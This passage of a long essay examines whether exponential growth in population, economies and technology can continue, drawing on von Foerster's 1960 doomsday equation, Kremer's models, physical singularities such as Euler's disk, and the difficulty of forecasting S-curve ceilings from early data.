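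Moving into space would extend growth for less time than one might hope. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would equal the sun's entire output after about 1,350 years. Using the output of a hundred billion stars like the sun, or roughly the whole galaxy, would allow another 1,100 years of growth.

By then the speed of light would be the main obstacle. Sandberg notes that the volume anyone can reach in time t is at most 4πc³t³/3. This volume doubles each time t grows by 26%, so the next doubling takes 260 years after the first thousand years of expansion, and 260,000 years after the first million. Suppose a civilisation already uses all of the sun's output and keeps growing by 2.3% a year. After about 700 years, it would need more stars than it could have reached, assuming stars are as dense everywhere as they are near the sun.

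Growth proportional to t³ corresponds to a feedback exponent of two-thirds, so it slows down but has no fixed ceiling. It is therefore not an S-curve, although any exponential still has to give way to it. (On the largest scales, the accelerating expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the total is finite after all.)

### Whether value can grow without matter or energy

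In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied similar arithmetic to the whole economy. If output grew 2% a year, it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present level after 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

Karnofsky concluded that growth at the present rate must belong to a brief and unusual period, since 8,200 years is short even by the standards of human history. He did not mean this as an argument against rapid growth in the near future. The present period could end in stagnation or collapse, but it could also lead to explosive growth before the economy reaches physical limits. If the economy doubled every four months, it would reach Karnofsky's impossible total in 78 years.

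An economist might answer that economic value can grow without using more material. A good novel uses no more paper than a bad one, and better software can run on the same computer. Sandberg similarly sees no obvious upper limit to knowledge, culture or pure value, and observes that the limits on information rule out only infinite storage.

A finite limit on information still implies a ceiling. If a region can hold at most 10⁴³ bits, its contents can be arranged in only finitely many ways. By any fixed standard, at least one of those arrangements is the best, and nothing can improve on it without more matter or energy. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how good the best arrangement is, because the number of possibilities, up to 2 to the power of 10⁴³, is too large to comprehend.

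Karnofsky's calculation of exponential growth is more useful here. If people made everything in the economy a million times as valuable without using any more material, that would extend growth at 2% a year by about 700 years. Value can probably outgrow matter by a great deal, but the value obtained from each unit of matter would have to keep rising, and improvements such as better novels could not plausibly raise it enough to sustain growth for 8,200 years.

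Murphy approached the same question through prices. If the economy keeps growing while energy use stays constant, and the price of energy doesn't rise in step, energy takes up a smaller and smaller share of spending. Eventually, one person could afford to buy the whole supply of something everybody needs to stay alive. Since others would bid up the price long before that, Murphy concluded that energy will always keep some minimum share. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that growth has to stop. The price of energy could rise in step with the economy while everything else keeps getting better. Murphy can rule that out only by also claiming that quality has a limit, and it is again uncertain where that limit lies.

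### Objections about demand and scale

A distant ceiling might matter less than the arithmetic implies. In his second post for CITP, from January 2018, Felten pointed out that computing power had already risen about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. People value computing for the things it improves, such as health, and each doubling improves those things less than the one before.

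Felten used chess programs as his example. Chess strength is measured by Elo rating, where a 100-point lead means the stronger player can expect to win 64% of the time. The programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. Its level after time T would then be roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line.

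The example depends on the scale, however. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so when ratings rise in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially. Chalmers had made the general point that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is another, such as its logarithm, on which it doesn't. He therefore asked for a measure that matches people's ordinary sense of what being far more intelligent means. By that standard, the steady rise in ratings counts as dramatic, because it took chess programs past every human player.

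Felten's point about computing in general is harder to dismiss. The world has already adapted to a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing, which is larger than a million-fold one. Researchers at Forethought would answer that computers have so far assisted human researchers and workers, whose numbers grow slowly, and that AI could replace them. Without that substitution, a million-fold gain in computing power would not be enough to support their argument.

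Recent trends don't support Modis's expectation that demand for computing will run out, as it did for thinner pocket calculators. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of a given level of language-model performance fell about 500-fold in less than three years. Over the same period, the computing hardware available to run such models grew about 2.5-fold a year. If demand were nearly saturated, companies would have needed less hardware as each chip did more work.

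The calculator is also a special case, because the human hand sets its ceiling. People have to press the keys, so nobody wants a thinner one. When computers do research or other work, demand for computing depends on how much of that work people want done. They may want far more than they can afford now, though presumably not an infinite amount.

Kelly objects that no moment on an exponential is special. He illustrates this with a chart in which Kurzweil plots major events along a straight line towards a singularity. Kurzweil's line stopped 30 years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, it showed the singularity already happening. Kelly adds that anyone who drew the same chart in 1800 would have reached the same conclusion about their own time. His most important point, in his view, is that people inside a great transition don't notice it. Those who first acquired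 language experienced no sudden break, and he expects the next hundred years to feel similarly ordinary.

But a four-month doubling is fast compared with the fixed human time scales that von Neumann described, wherever it falls on the S-curve. Language spread over many generations, so it is a poor guide to a change that takes less than one generation.

### Growth in steps

According to Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson fitted a small number of exponential growth "modes" to estimates of world output over the last two million years. The modes correspond to hunting, farming and industry, and their doubling times are 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. A hyperbola fitted the data less well.

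Within each mode, the growth rate is roughly constant. A new mode then takes over in less time than output took to double in the old one, and growth becomes about 100 times faster. This model limits the growth rate in each mode, while output keeps rising. Someone who lived through a transition would see growth accelerate sharply and might extrapolate it to infinity, but growth would then settle into a new exponential.

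The world economy's doubling time fell by a factor of 246 from hunting to farming and, if the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, by a factor of 144 from farming to industry. Another fall of that size would give an economy that doubles every nine to 16 days. However, doubling every 6.3 years means growing almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never done. With a more realistic industrial doubling time of 20 years, the fall from farming to industry is a factor of only 45, and another fall by a factor of 45 to 246 would give an economy that doubles every one to five months.

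Hanson also had a specific reason to expect that machines could bring such a change. An economy of human workers can't grow much faster than people can raise and train children, but factories can build machines as fast as customers want them. In his model of an economy where machines can replace people, output doubles in months instead of years, even though the model doesn't assume that faster economic growth speeds up technological progress. The number of machine minds grows so quickly that it may soon strain the available resources, and consumption per mind tends to fall.

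A mode like this couldn't last long. The sun's total power output is only 44 doublings above present energy use. Unless the economy came to use far less energy for each unit of economic output, it would need all of the sun's power in less than four years if it doubled every month, and in about 18 years if it doubled every five months.

If every mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next transition would come in the twenty-first century. But Hanson's series contains only two transitions, and almost all of the two million years it covers predate modern statistics, so its estimates of world output for those years are largely guesses.

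## Real processes that headed for infinity and what stopped them

The most famous forecast of an infinity on a definite date also relied on rough estimates of ancient populations. In a paper published in *Science* in November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, begin by rejecting the S-curve. They accept that it works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, where every newcomer competes with the rest for the same food. But people can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be a stronger player, and its growth rate would rise with its size instead of falling. They wrote this as

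dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k),

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. After fitting the solution to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, they had

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The power 0.99 is their value of k. It corresponds to a feedback exponent of 2.01, so each doubling uses up about half of the time that remains. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was 7%.

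The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the estimate had an uncertainty of more than five years, so the exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population either. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), he used the equation as an attention-getting argument for birth control. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician. An early plan for the article had humanity "choke" to death, which became our great-great-grandchildren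 being "squeezed to death" in the published version.

### Sixty-six years of the doomsday equation

The next table compares the formula's values for 1 January of each year with the UN's mid-year estimates. The estimate for 1975 comes from Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, the one for 1990 from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*, and the other three from a copy of the UN series in *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024).

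| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

The formula gives a world population of 205 billion at the start of 2026. The UN projects about 8.3 billion for July of that year, according to Population Matters' *World population*.

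MacEachern's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026) reports that the formula did better than most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Before that, population was running ahead of the formula. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 letter to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

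The formula probably deserves little credit for being nearly right around 1990. It was 10% too low in 1975, and it came close around 1990 because actual population, which had been above the formula's curve, was then dropping below it. Growth rates reveal the slowdown earlier than totals do. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak to 1963, when population was growing by over 2% a year and the formula called for only 1.6%. The actual rate has fallen ever since, to less than 1% by 2020, while the formula's rate has climbed. Total population therefore stayed above the formula's prediction for about 30 years after its growth rate began to fall.

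The fit to the distant past was also weaker than it seemed. Von Foerster and his students claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko refitted the curve to modern estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found that the steep hyperbola describes only the period from about 1700 to 2000. Growth before then was much slower, and the curve that fits it becomes infinite in 3130. On these figures, Charlemagne would have been off by eleven centuries. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels, which Charlemagne could not have foreseen from his data.

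### Why growth slowed although food did not run out

The coalition argument was right about food. Food supply per person rose from about 2,200 calories a day in the early 1960s to more than 2,900, while the number of people more than doubled. Food matters here because people who doubt that growth can continue usually expect some resource to run out, and for population it is the obvious candidate.

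The 1960 formula was wrong about the source of the growth. In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the boom came less from births than from falling mortality, above all among children. Growth from that source is limited because a death rate can't go below zero. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. If that rate had continued and nobody had died again, the population would have grown by 3.5% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from 1999 onwards, and by November 2025 it requires the population to double within months. Even with unlimited food and room, the population couldn't have become infinite, because there is a limit to how fast people can have children.

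Growth never came near that limit, because families got smaller. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s. The average was down to 3.3 in 1990 and is now 2.3, according to UN figures reported by IISD, a policy institute. Demographers still argue about the causes, but commonly cited ones include better child survival, schooling for girls, contraception, and life in cities, where children cost more and earn less than on farms.

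This is roughly what the peoplo-stat was supposed to achieve, and it happened mostly without deliberate control. China and India used coercion, but fertility also fell in countries whose governments did very little. The fall in fertility is a better example than car accidents of Modis's claim that societies rein in a trend that gets out of hand.

But even at its fastest, world population took 30 years or more to double. That is about a generation, so parents could respond within a single doubling. Average fertility took over 40 years to halve. In that time, a technology that doubled every four months would double more than 120 times.

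### More people, more ideas

A fitted curve gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue. The economist Michael Kremer gave such a reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and Sandberg sets out the equations.

Let L be the population and A the level of technology. Kremer makes output proportional to (AL)^(1−α), with α between zero and one. Because land is fixed, twice as many people produce less than twice as much food. He also assumes, as Malthus did, that the population grows until income per head is back at subsistence. Output per head is proportional to A^(1−α)L^(−α), so for it to stay constant, L must be proportional to A^((1−α)/α). Better technology therefore leads to a larger population, and population grows at (1−α)/α times the rate of technology.

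The last assumption is that technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, or dA/dt = BLA, where B is a constant. Everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone else can use the idea for free. Together these give

dL/dt = B((1−α)/α)L²,

which is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of exactly 2, very close to von Foerster's fitted 2.01.

Kremer also found a natural experiment in the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut several populations off from one another. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia. Tasmanians had lost some of their tools, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer's model predicts this order, but the comparison has only five cases, and a larger landmass also tends to have more kinds of plants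 and animals that people can domesticate.

In the loop, more people produce better technology, and better technology supports more people. Only the second link has clearly broken. In countries that have grown richer since the nineteenth century, the gains have raised incomes, and people have had fewer children. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth falls again once incomes are high enough. Korotayev and his colleagues got a similar result by adding literacy to their equations. Better technology helps pay for schools, and literate women have fewer children, so population levels off instead of continuing along a hyperbola.

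If the second link breaks and population (L) stops growing, Kremer's equation dA/dt = BLA gives ordinary exponential growth. Technology (A) no longer becomes infinite at a finite date, but it keeps improving at the percentage rate it had reached when population stopped growing. Heylighen, whose work Sandberg summarises, is more optimistic. He thinks that parents who raise fewer children invest more in each, so the loop can continue through growth in what people know instead of how many of them there are.

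### What follows the hyperbola

In their fit to world population, Johansen and Sornette wrote N as proportional to 1/(time left)^α, where α is now the steepness of the curve. Yakovenko reports that they tried three end dates and found the best α for each: 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. All three values are close to 1, which would give a plain hyperbola, so the data up to 2000 hardly distinguished between dates twenty years apart. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* adds that a doomsday in 2100, with α = 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

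It's even harder to tell from the hyperbola what will replace it. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitsa proposed a cut-off in the 1990s. On a hyperbola, the number of people added each year is C/(T−t)², where T is the infinite date and C a constant. Kapitsa changed this to

dN/dt = C/((T−t)² + θ²),

with θ = 42 years, T = 2007 and C = 1.86 × 10¹¹. As long as T is centuries away, the extra term makes no difference. When T arrives, it keeps the yearly increase down to C/θ², or 105 million people. After that the increase shrinks as it had grown, and population levels off at about 14 billion. He chose θ to fit the data but thought of it as the length of a human generation, the shortest time in which a population can really change.

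Yakovenko puts his cut-off in the population itself:

N = C/√((T−t)² + θ²),

with T = 2030, θ = 32 years and C = 2.63 × 10¹¹. This too is a hyperbola until shortly before T, but it then peaks at 8.2 billion and comes down as steeply as it went up.

| Forecast | Highest population | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kapitsa | 14 billion | approached gradually, never reached |
| Yakovenko | 8.2 billion | 2030 |
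| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 9 billion | about 2056 |

The UN's forecast is in *WPP2024 Key Messages* (UN DESA, 2024). The last row comes from two economists who used more recent birth records. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their estimate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, below the 2.20 needed to keep the population stable. They acknowledge that the difference is within the margin of error.

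Neither of the physicists' cut-offs has matched the data well so far. According to StatisticsTimes, the yearly increase peaked at almost 94 million in 1990, 17 years before Kapitsa's date. Yakovenko's maximum population is lower than the UN's estimate for 2026, and the population is still growing by about 70 million a year. He fitted World Bank data, which are only about half a percent below the UN's. His peak falls in 2030 because his equation is symmetrical about the date when the earlier equation reached infinity, and nothing about fertility or mortality requires that symmetry.

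Sandberg describes a 1979 model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera in which population and technology grow together while using up nonrenewable resources. Growth is hyperbolic at first, and the same early data are compatible with three outcomes. If the resources run short early, population levels off and then probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues until another limit takes effect. If the population gets very large with resources still to spare, it goes on growing double exponentially.

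### World output and the broken loop

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, built the most careful hyperbolic model of economic output. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits the model to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Earlier modellers had fitted a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as errors. Roodman included random shocks in the growth process itself, so the effects of a good century carry over to the next and the model produces a range of possible futures.

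Nearly all of those futures reach infinity, and the median date is 2047. Roodman didn't take this literally. He concluded that the forces behind long-run growth are unstable, and that history gives us little reason to count on stable growth of a few percent a year. When he added natural resources to the model, it could also produce collapse.

There are two reasons to be wary of the 2047 figure. First, no records of output exist for most of those 12,000 years, so the estimates are largely population figures multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence. The hyperbola in output therefore mostly repeats the hyperbola in population and can't confirm it. Second, the economy has already left the curve, with world output growth falling from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in recent decades. Roodman's model repeatedly predicts more growth than occurred in this period, much as von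 Foerster's formula did.

On Kremer's account, growth stopped accelerating for the same reason in both cases. Societies used to turn extra output into more people, some of whom had new ideas. They now turn it into larger houses and better phones. A tractor can replace a farm worker's labor, but not the ideas that worker might have had. Governments and companies can hire more researchers, but they have to draw them from other jobs, and the supply of people is limited.

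Artificial intelligence could restore the loop if it can do research. Money would then buy computers, computers would act as researchers, and their discoveries would make more money. In Kremer's terms, L would grow with output again, this time without the delay of raising and training people, which Hanson identified as a limit.

This makes the end of hyperbolic population growth weak evidence against an AI takeoff. The loop failed because higher incomes stopped producing more people, and AI would bypass that step. But the argument assumes that the other link, from researchers to growth, still works as Kremer supposed, with each new researcher adding as much to the growth rate as the last. It also assumes that machines can do all of a researcher's work. The long history of hyperbolic growth can't establish either assumption, because for nearly all of that time there were no professional researchers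 whose productivity one could measure.

### A disk that speeds up as it stops

In all the models so far, the thing that becomes infinite is physical and needs resources to grow. People need food and space, and an economy needs energy. But a process can head for infinity even with finite resources, as the motion of a coin spinning on a table does.

A coin spun on its edge soon begins to wobble. As it settles, the point where it touches the table runs around faster and faster, with a rising whirr, and then the coin suddenly stops. A toy called Euler's disk, a heavy steel disk on a slightly concave mirror, makes this last a minute or two. The mathematician Keith Moffatt analysed the motion in *Euler's disk and its finite-time singularity* (2000).

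If the disk has radius a and lies at a small angle α to the table, the contact point circles at a rate Ω given by

Ω² sin α = 4g/a,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The disk's energy is 3/2 × Mga sin α, where M is its mass. As friction drains the energy, the angle shrinks towards zero and Ω heads for infinity. The rate diverges because the energy is running out.

How quickly this happens depends on how the disk loses energy. Moffatt assumed that it does so by squeezing the thin wedge of air underneath, which takes power proportional to 1/α². Setting the rate of energy loss equal to this power makes α³ proportional to the time left, so Ω is proportional to (time left)^(−1/6).

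For a 400-gram disk with a radius of 3.75 centimetres that starts at an angle of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, this means roughly 100 seconds of motion. The contact point begins at 16 turns a second. The rate doubles each time the remaining time shrinks 64-fold, so it reaches 32 turns a second with a second and a half to go. With a hundredth of a second to go, it is at about 75, roughly five times its starting rate. The equation predicts that the rate will become infinite, but it fails at around that point or very shortly after, because the disk would have to fall faster than gravity can pull it.

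The total number of turns is finite even on paper. Adding up Ω over the whole 100 seconds gives about 2,000.

Other physicists soon challenged Moffatt's claim about air. Van den Engh, Nelson and Roach (2000), in *Numismatic gyrations*, found that disks didn't spin much longer in a vacuum, which suggests that most of the energy goes into friction with the table. Easwar, Rouyer and Menon (2002), in *Speeding to a stop*, measured the motion and found a power closer to −1/3 than to Moffatt's −1/6. A disk that loses a fixed amount of energy on every turn would have a power of −1/3. The dispute is only about how steeply the rate climbs, because the geometry makes the rate diverge under any kind of friction that brings the angle to zero in a finite time.

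If friction with the table uses the same amount of energy on each turn, a fixed supply of energy limits the number of turns but not how quickly they follow one another. Similarly, if each new generation of a technology used up a fixed amount of some scarce material, the supply would limit the number of generations, but they could still come faster and faster until the material ran out. Limiting the rate would take a further constraint, such as the time needed to build a factory.

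The comparison is limited because the disk accomplishes nothing by turning faster. In Solomonoff's equations, the size of a community of machines becomes infinite. Each machine needs hardware and power, so a limit on the total supply of these also limits how far the community can grow.

### A drop that breaks away

As a drop falls from a tap, a neck of water connects it to the water above until the neck breaks. Surface tension squeezes the neck harder as it thins, because the pressure is inversely proportional to the neck's radius. For water, the radius shrinks roughly in proportion to (time left before the break)^(2/3). It is about 0.3 mm a millisecond before the break and about 0.003 mm a microsecond before it. In the equations, the pressure becomes infinite when the radius reaches zero.

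Before that, once the neck is down to some tens of nanometres, the viscosity of water, which hardly mattered earlier, controls how quickly the neck thins. The physicist Jens Eggers worked out the form of this stage in 1993. Viscosity changes the exponents in the equations, but the pressure still heads for infinity. The rise is cut off when the neck is a few molecules wide and water can no longer be treated as a continuous substance, with only about a billionth of a second remaining.

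The infinite date in this case marks a real event, when one body of water becomes two. Johansen and Sornette's idea that a singularity signals a change of regime fits a dripping tap very well. It fits world population badly, because nothing in particular was due to happen to humanity in 2026, and the change that did occur was a slow decline in family size that began in the 1960s.

Water follows its equation until a billionth of a second before the point where it reaches infinity, whereas population left its curve more than 30 years before that point, when it was only about twice as large as in 1960. Physicists know where the equation fails for water because they know the size of a molecule. Predicting where population would leave its curve would have required knowing how many children parents in 1990 would want. Forecasts of technology seem closer to the population case, because no one can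 look up the point at which chip supply, regulation or a lack of good ideas might interrupt research.

### Infinite computation

A few physicists have looked for a process with no cut-off. The boldest proposal is Tipler's Omega Point theory, which he developed with the cosmologist John Barrow and then in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). It requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses. If the universe collapses at different speeds in different directions, some regions become hotter than others. This temperature difference can drive an engine, and the difference grows without limit as the universe shrinks.

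Lloyd's formula makes a computer's speed proportional to its energy. If the usable energy is inversely proportional to the time left before the final collapse, a computer could perform the same number of operations each time the remaining time falls to a tenth of what it was, which happens infinitely many times before the end. Its memory can also grow if energy rises faster than the radius falls, because the Bekenstein bound depends on energy times radius. Sandberg notes that the end comes after a finite time by the universe's clock, but the minds inside never reach it because they always have more thinking ahead of them.

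Even if its other assumptions hold, the scheme depends on physics that nobody has worked out. General relativity probably stops working about 10⁻⁴³ seconds before the end, when quantum effects on gravity become dominant. The time remaining shrinks tenfold only about 61 times between ten billion years and 10⁻⁴³ seconds. If the process stops there, the total is about 61 times the amount for one tenfold step, which might be enormous but is finite.

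The larger problem is that the universe doesn't seem to be heading for a collapse. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up. Tipler has replied that intelligent life could reverse the expansion by annihilating matter on a huge scale, and that it must do so because his theory requires it. But the theory depends on the collapse, so it can't be used as evidence that the collapse will happen.

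Freeman Dyson took the opposite approach in *Time without end* (1979). He assumed a universe that expands forever and asked whether life could keep thinking in it with a limited store of energy. He proposed that life slow its thinking by cooling down. He argued that a creature's speed of thought is proportional to its temperature, and its power use to the square of its temperature. A creature that cools to half its temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy.

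Very cold creatures have trouble getting rid of their waste heat, so Dyson proposed that they hibernate for longer and longer periods. If the share of time they spend awake is proportional to their temperature, their average amount of thinking per year is proportional to the temperature squared, and their energy use per year to the temperature cubed. If the temperature falls in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe, the total amount of thought grows without limit, as t^(1/4). The energy used each year falls as t^(−9/8), which is just fast enough to keep the total finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on less energy than the sun gives off in a day.

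This total grows without limit given unlimited time, but its growth is very far from a takeoff. Each doubling takes 15 times as long as all the growth before it, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of −3 in the growth equation.

The 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating also undermined Dyson's scheme. In *Life, the Universe, and Nothing*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman (2000) pointed out that a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating never cools below about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a creature colder than that can't get rid of heat. Erasing a bit therefore always takes at least a very small amount of energy, and because the energy within reach is finite, the creature can erase only a finite number of bits.

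## Whether data can tell an exponential from an S-curve before it bends

Nothing physical can grow forever, so every exponential trend has to bend eventually. It is hard to predict when from early data, because they mostly show how fast something is growing and contain very little information about where it will stop.

### Two ceilings and one set of data

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the difficulty with a more general version of the logistic equation ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve):

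dX/dt = kH(X)X

Here k is the initial growth rate, and H is a damping factor that starts at one and falls to zero when X reaches the ceiling. In the ordinary logistic equation, H is 1 − X/K, where K is the ceiling. This factor hardly affects the data while X is small, so early data help estimate k and little else. After the inflection point, new data improve the estimate of K but add little information about k.

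Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) applies the term to the maximum size in models of tumour growth when only small tumours have been measured. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve determined the ceiling in principle, but the range of plausible values was still extremely wide.

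Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000.

| Time | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 4 years | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 years 8 months | 48.4 | 50.8 |
| 8 years | 204 | 255 |
| 10 years | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 years | 970 | 24,700 |
| 20 years | 999 | 91,300 |

After five years and eight months, the curve with the lower ceiling has reached 4.8% of that ceiling, and the curve with the higher ceiling has reached 0.05% of its own. Their values differ by less than 5%, so if measurements are typically off by 10%, a single measurement can't tell the curves apart.

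Averaging many measurements helps little, because the analyst doesn't know the exact starting level or growth rate, and an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate fits most of the bend. The remaining curvature is about half a percent. If the errors are independent, the analyst would need nearly 1,400 measurements in those five years and eight months for the difference between the curves to reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously.

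Measuring once a month would give only 69 measurements. Data from the lower curve would then typically be compatible with any ceiling above about 200, or with no ceiling. The bend would usually become detectable nearly two years later, when the curve had reached about 15% of its ceiling and X had tripled again.

This calculation understates the difficulty, because it assumes the analyst knows that the curve is logistic. Three perfectly accurate measurements would then determine the whole curve. Sandberg and colleagues give an example where even infinitely many such measurements, all taken before the bend, would not reveal the ceiling. If H stays at exactly one until X is half the ceiling and then begins to fall, growth is purely exponential up to that point, whatever the ceiling is. Verhulst's second equation, from 1845, behaves similarly.

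Real processes can come close to such a curve. The first buyers of a new product are often unlike later ones. If enthusiasts buy it for its novelty and everyone else waits until it is useful, sales to enthusiasts contain no information about how many other people will want it. Fitting a logistic curve to those sales will still produce a ceiling, because the software always returns one. The precision of that estimate comes from the choice of equation, not from the data.

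Fitted S-curves also tend to put the bend close to the present. In a simulated epidemic that Sandberg and colleagues used, the true midpoint came around day 20, but fits made before then kept placing it near the day of the forecast. One reason is that a few measurements that are low by chance at the end of the series look like the start of a slowdown.

Modis acknowledges this bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), where he writes that all fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as their constraints allow. To compensate, he makes several fits that weight the data differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He called this bad luck, since it was within his margin of error.

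### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis and Alain Debecker estimated the margin of error from about 35,000 fits to artificial data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

That is useful for a process already past its midpoint, but half of an S-curve includes the inflection point, so the rule can't help determine whether a trend that still looks exponential is about to bend. The rule also accounts only for measurement error. The artificial data came from logistic curves, so the simulation can't show what happens when the real process follows some other curve.

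The two S-curves that Modis fitted to world population show how large that other kind of error can be. The curve fitted to 1900 to 2009 levels off at no more than about 10 billion people. The curve fitted to the years 0 to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion, at least 175 times as high. Even at the bottom of his 75% margin of error, the second ceiling would be over 400 billion.

The long series has one data point every 50 years, too few to show the slowdown of the late twentieth century. At the end of the data, the S-curve and its exponential differ by only about a third of 1% (the p/(1−p) gap from Modis's table). Estimates of ancient populations are far less accurate than that, so the fit can't have found the ceiling by detecting a bend.

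The logistic curve also did not fit those 2,000 years. On a logistic curve the percentage growth rate can only fall, but world population's rate rose for centuries before it peaked in the 1960s. The 75% margin describes how uncertain the ceiling would be if population had followed a logistic curve all along.

Modis suggests that both ceilings could be right if new S-curves follow the present one. If so, the predicted ceiling depends on which period of history the forecaster chose.

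### An epidemic in Spain

Epidemics should be a favourable case for predicting when growth will bend, because specialists understand how infection spreads, data arrive every day, and the number of people who can catch the disease has a known limit. But Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*.

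Their model adds lockdown to a standard model of infection. Each day, a share q of the people who are at risk go into confinement, and a share p of those in confinement leave it. While few people have caught the disease, the number of infections initially grows at a daily rate of β − γ, where β measures how readily the disease spreads and γ is the rate at which patients recover or die. As people stay home, the growth rate moves towards

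βp/(p + q) − γ.

If this is negative, infections peak and then decline. If it is positive, the curve bends, but infections keep growing exponentially at a slower rate until the disease runs out of people to infect.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began. The middle estimates were β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, p = 0.007 and q = 0.062. With these values, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to 31 days. On a chart this looks like an epidemic coming under control, but infections would still double every month. If 0.3% of confined people left confinement each day instead of 0.7% (p = 0.003 instead of 0.007), infections would start to fall. Two weeks of data could not distinguish between such similar values of p.

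The fit gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Infections peaked around 18 April, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The Spanish government was reacting to the same curve that the model was used to forecast, and it closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. That closure may have been enough to produce the peak.

To test whether better data would have helped, Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to perfect data generated by the model itself with the values above. This fit gave 97% confidence that the epidemic was not under control, which was correct. Here, perfect data largely settled whether there would be a peak. But the range of possible case numbers still widened very quickly, and adding more data didn't always narrow it. After the real peak in Spain, actual cases departed from the most likely forecast within about two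 weeks, and the model could date the end of the epidemic only to within about three months.

The Spanish case also shows that a bend is not reliable evidence of a nearby ceiling. Growth can slow because it is approaching a limit or because it is shifting to a slower exponential, and the two look the same for a while. Simple S-curves can't represent the second pattern, because they always level off.

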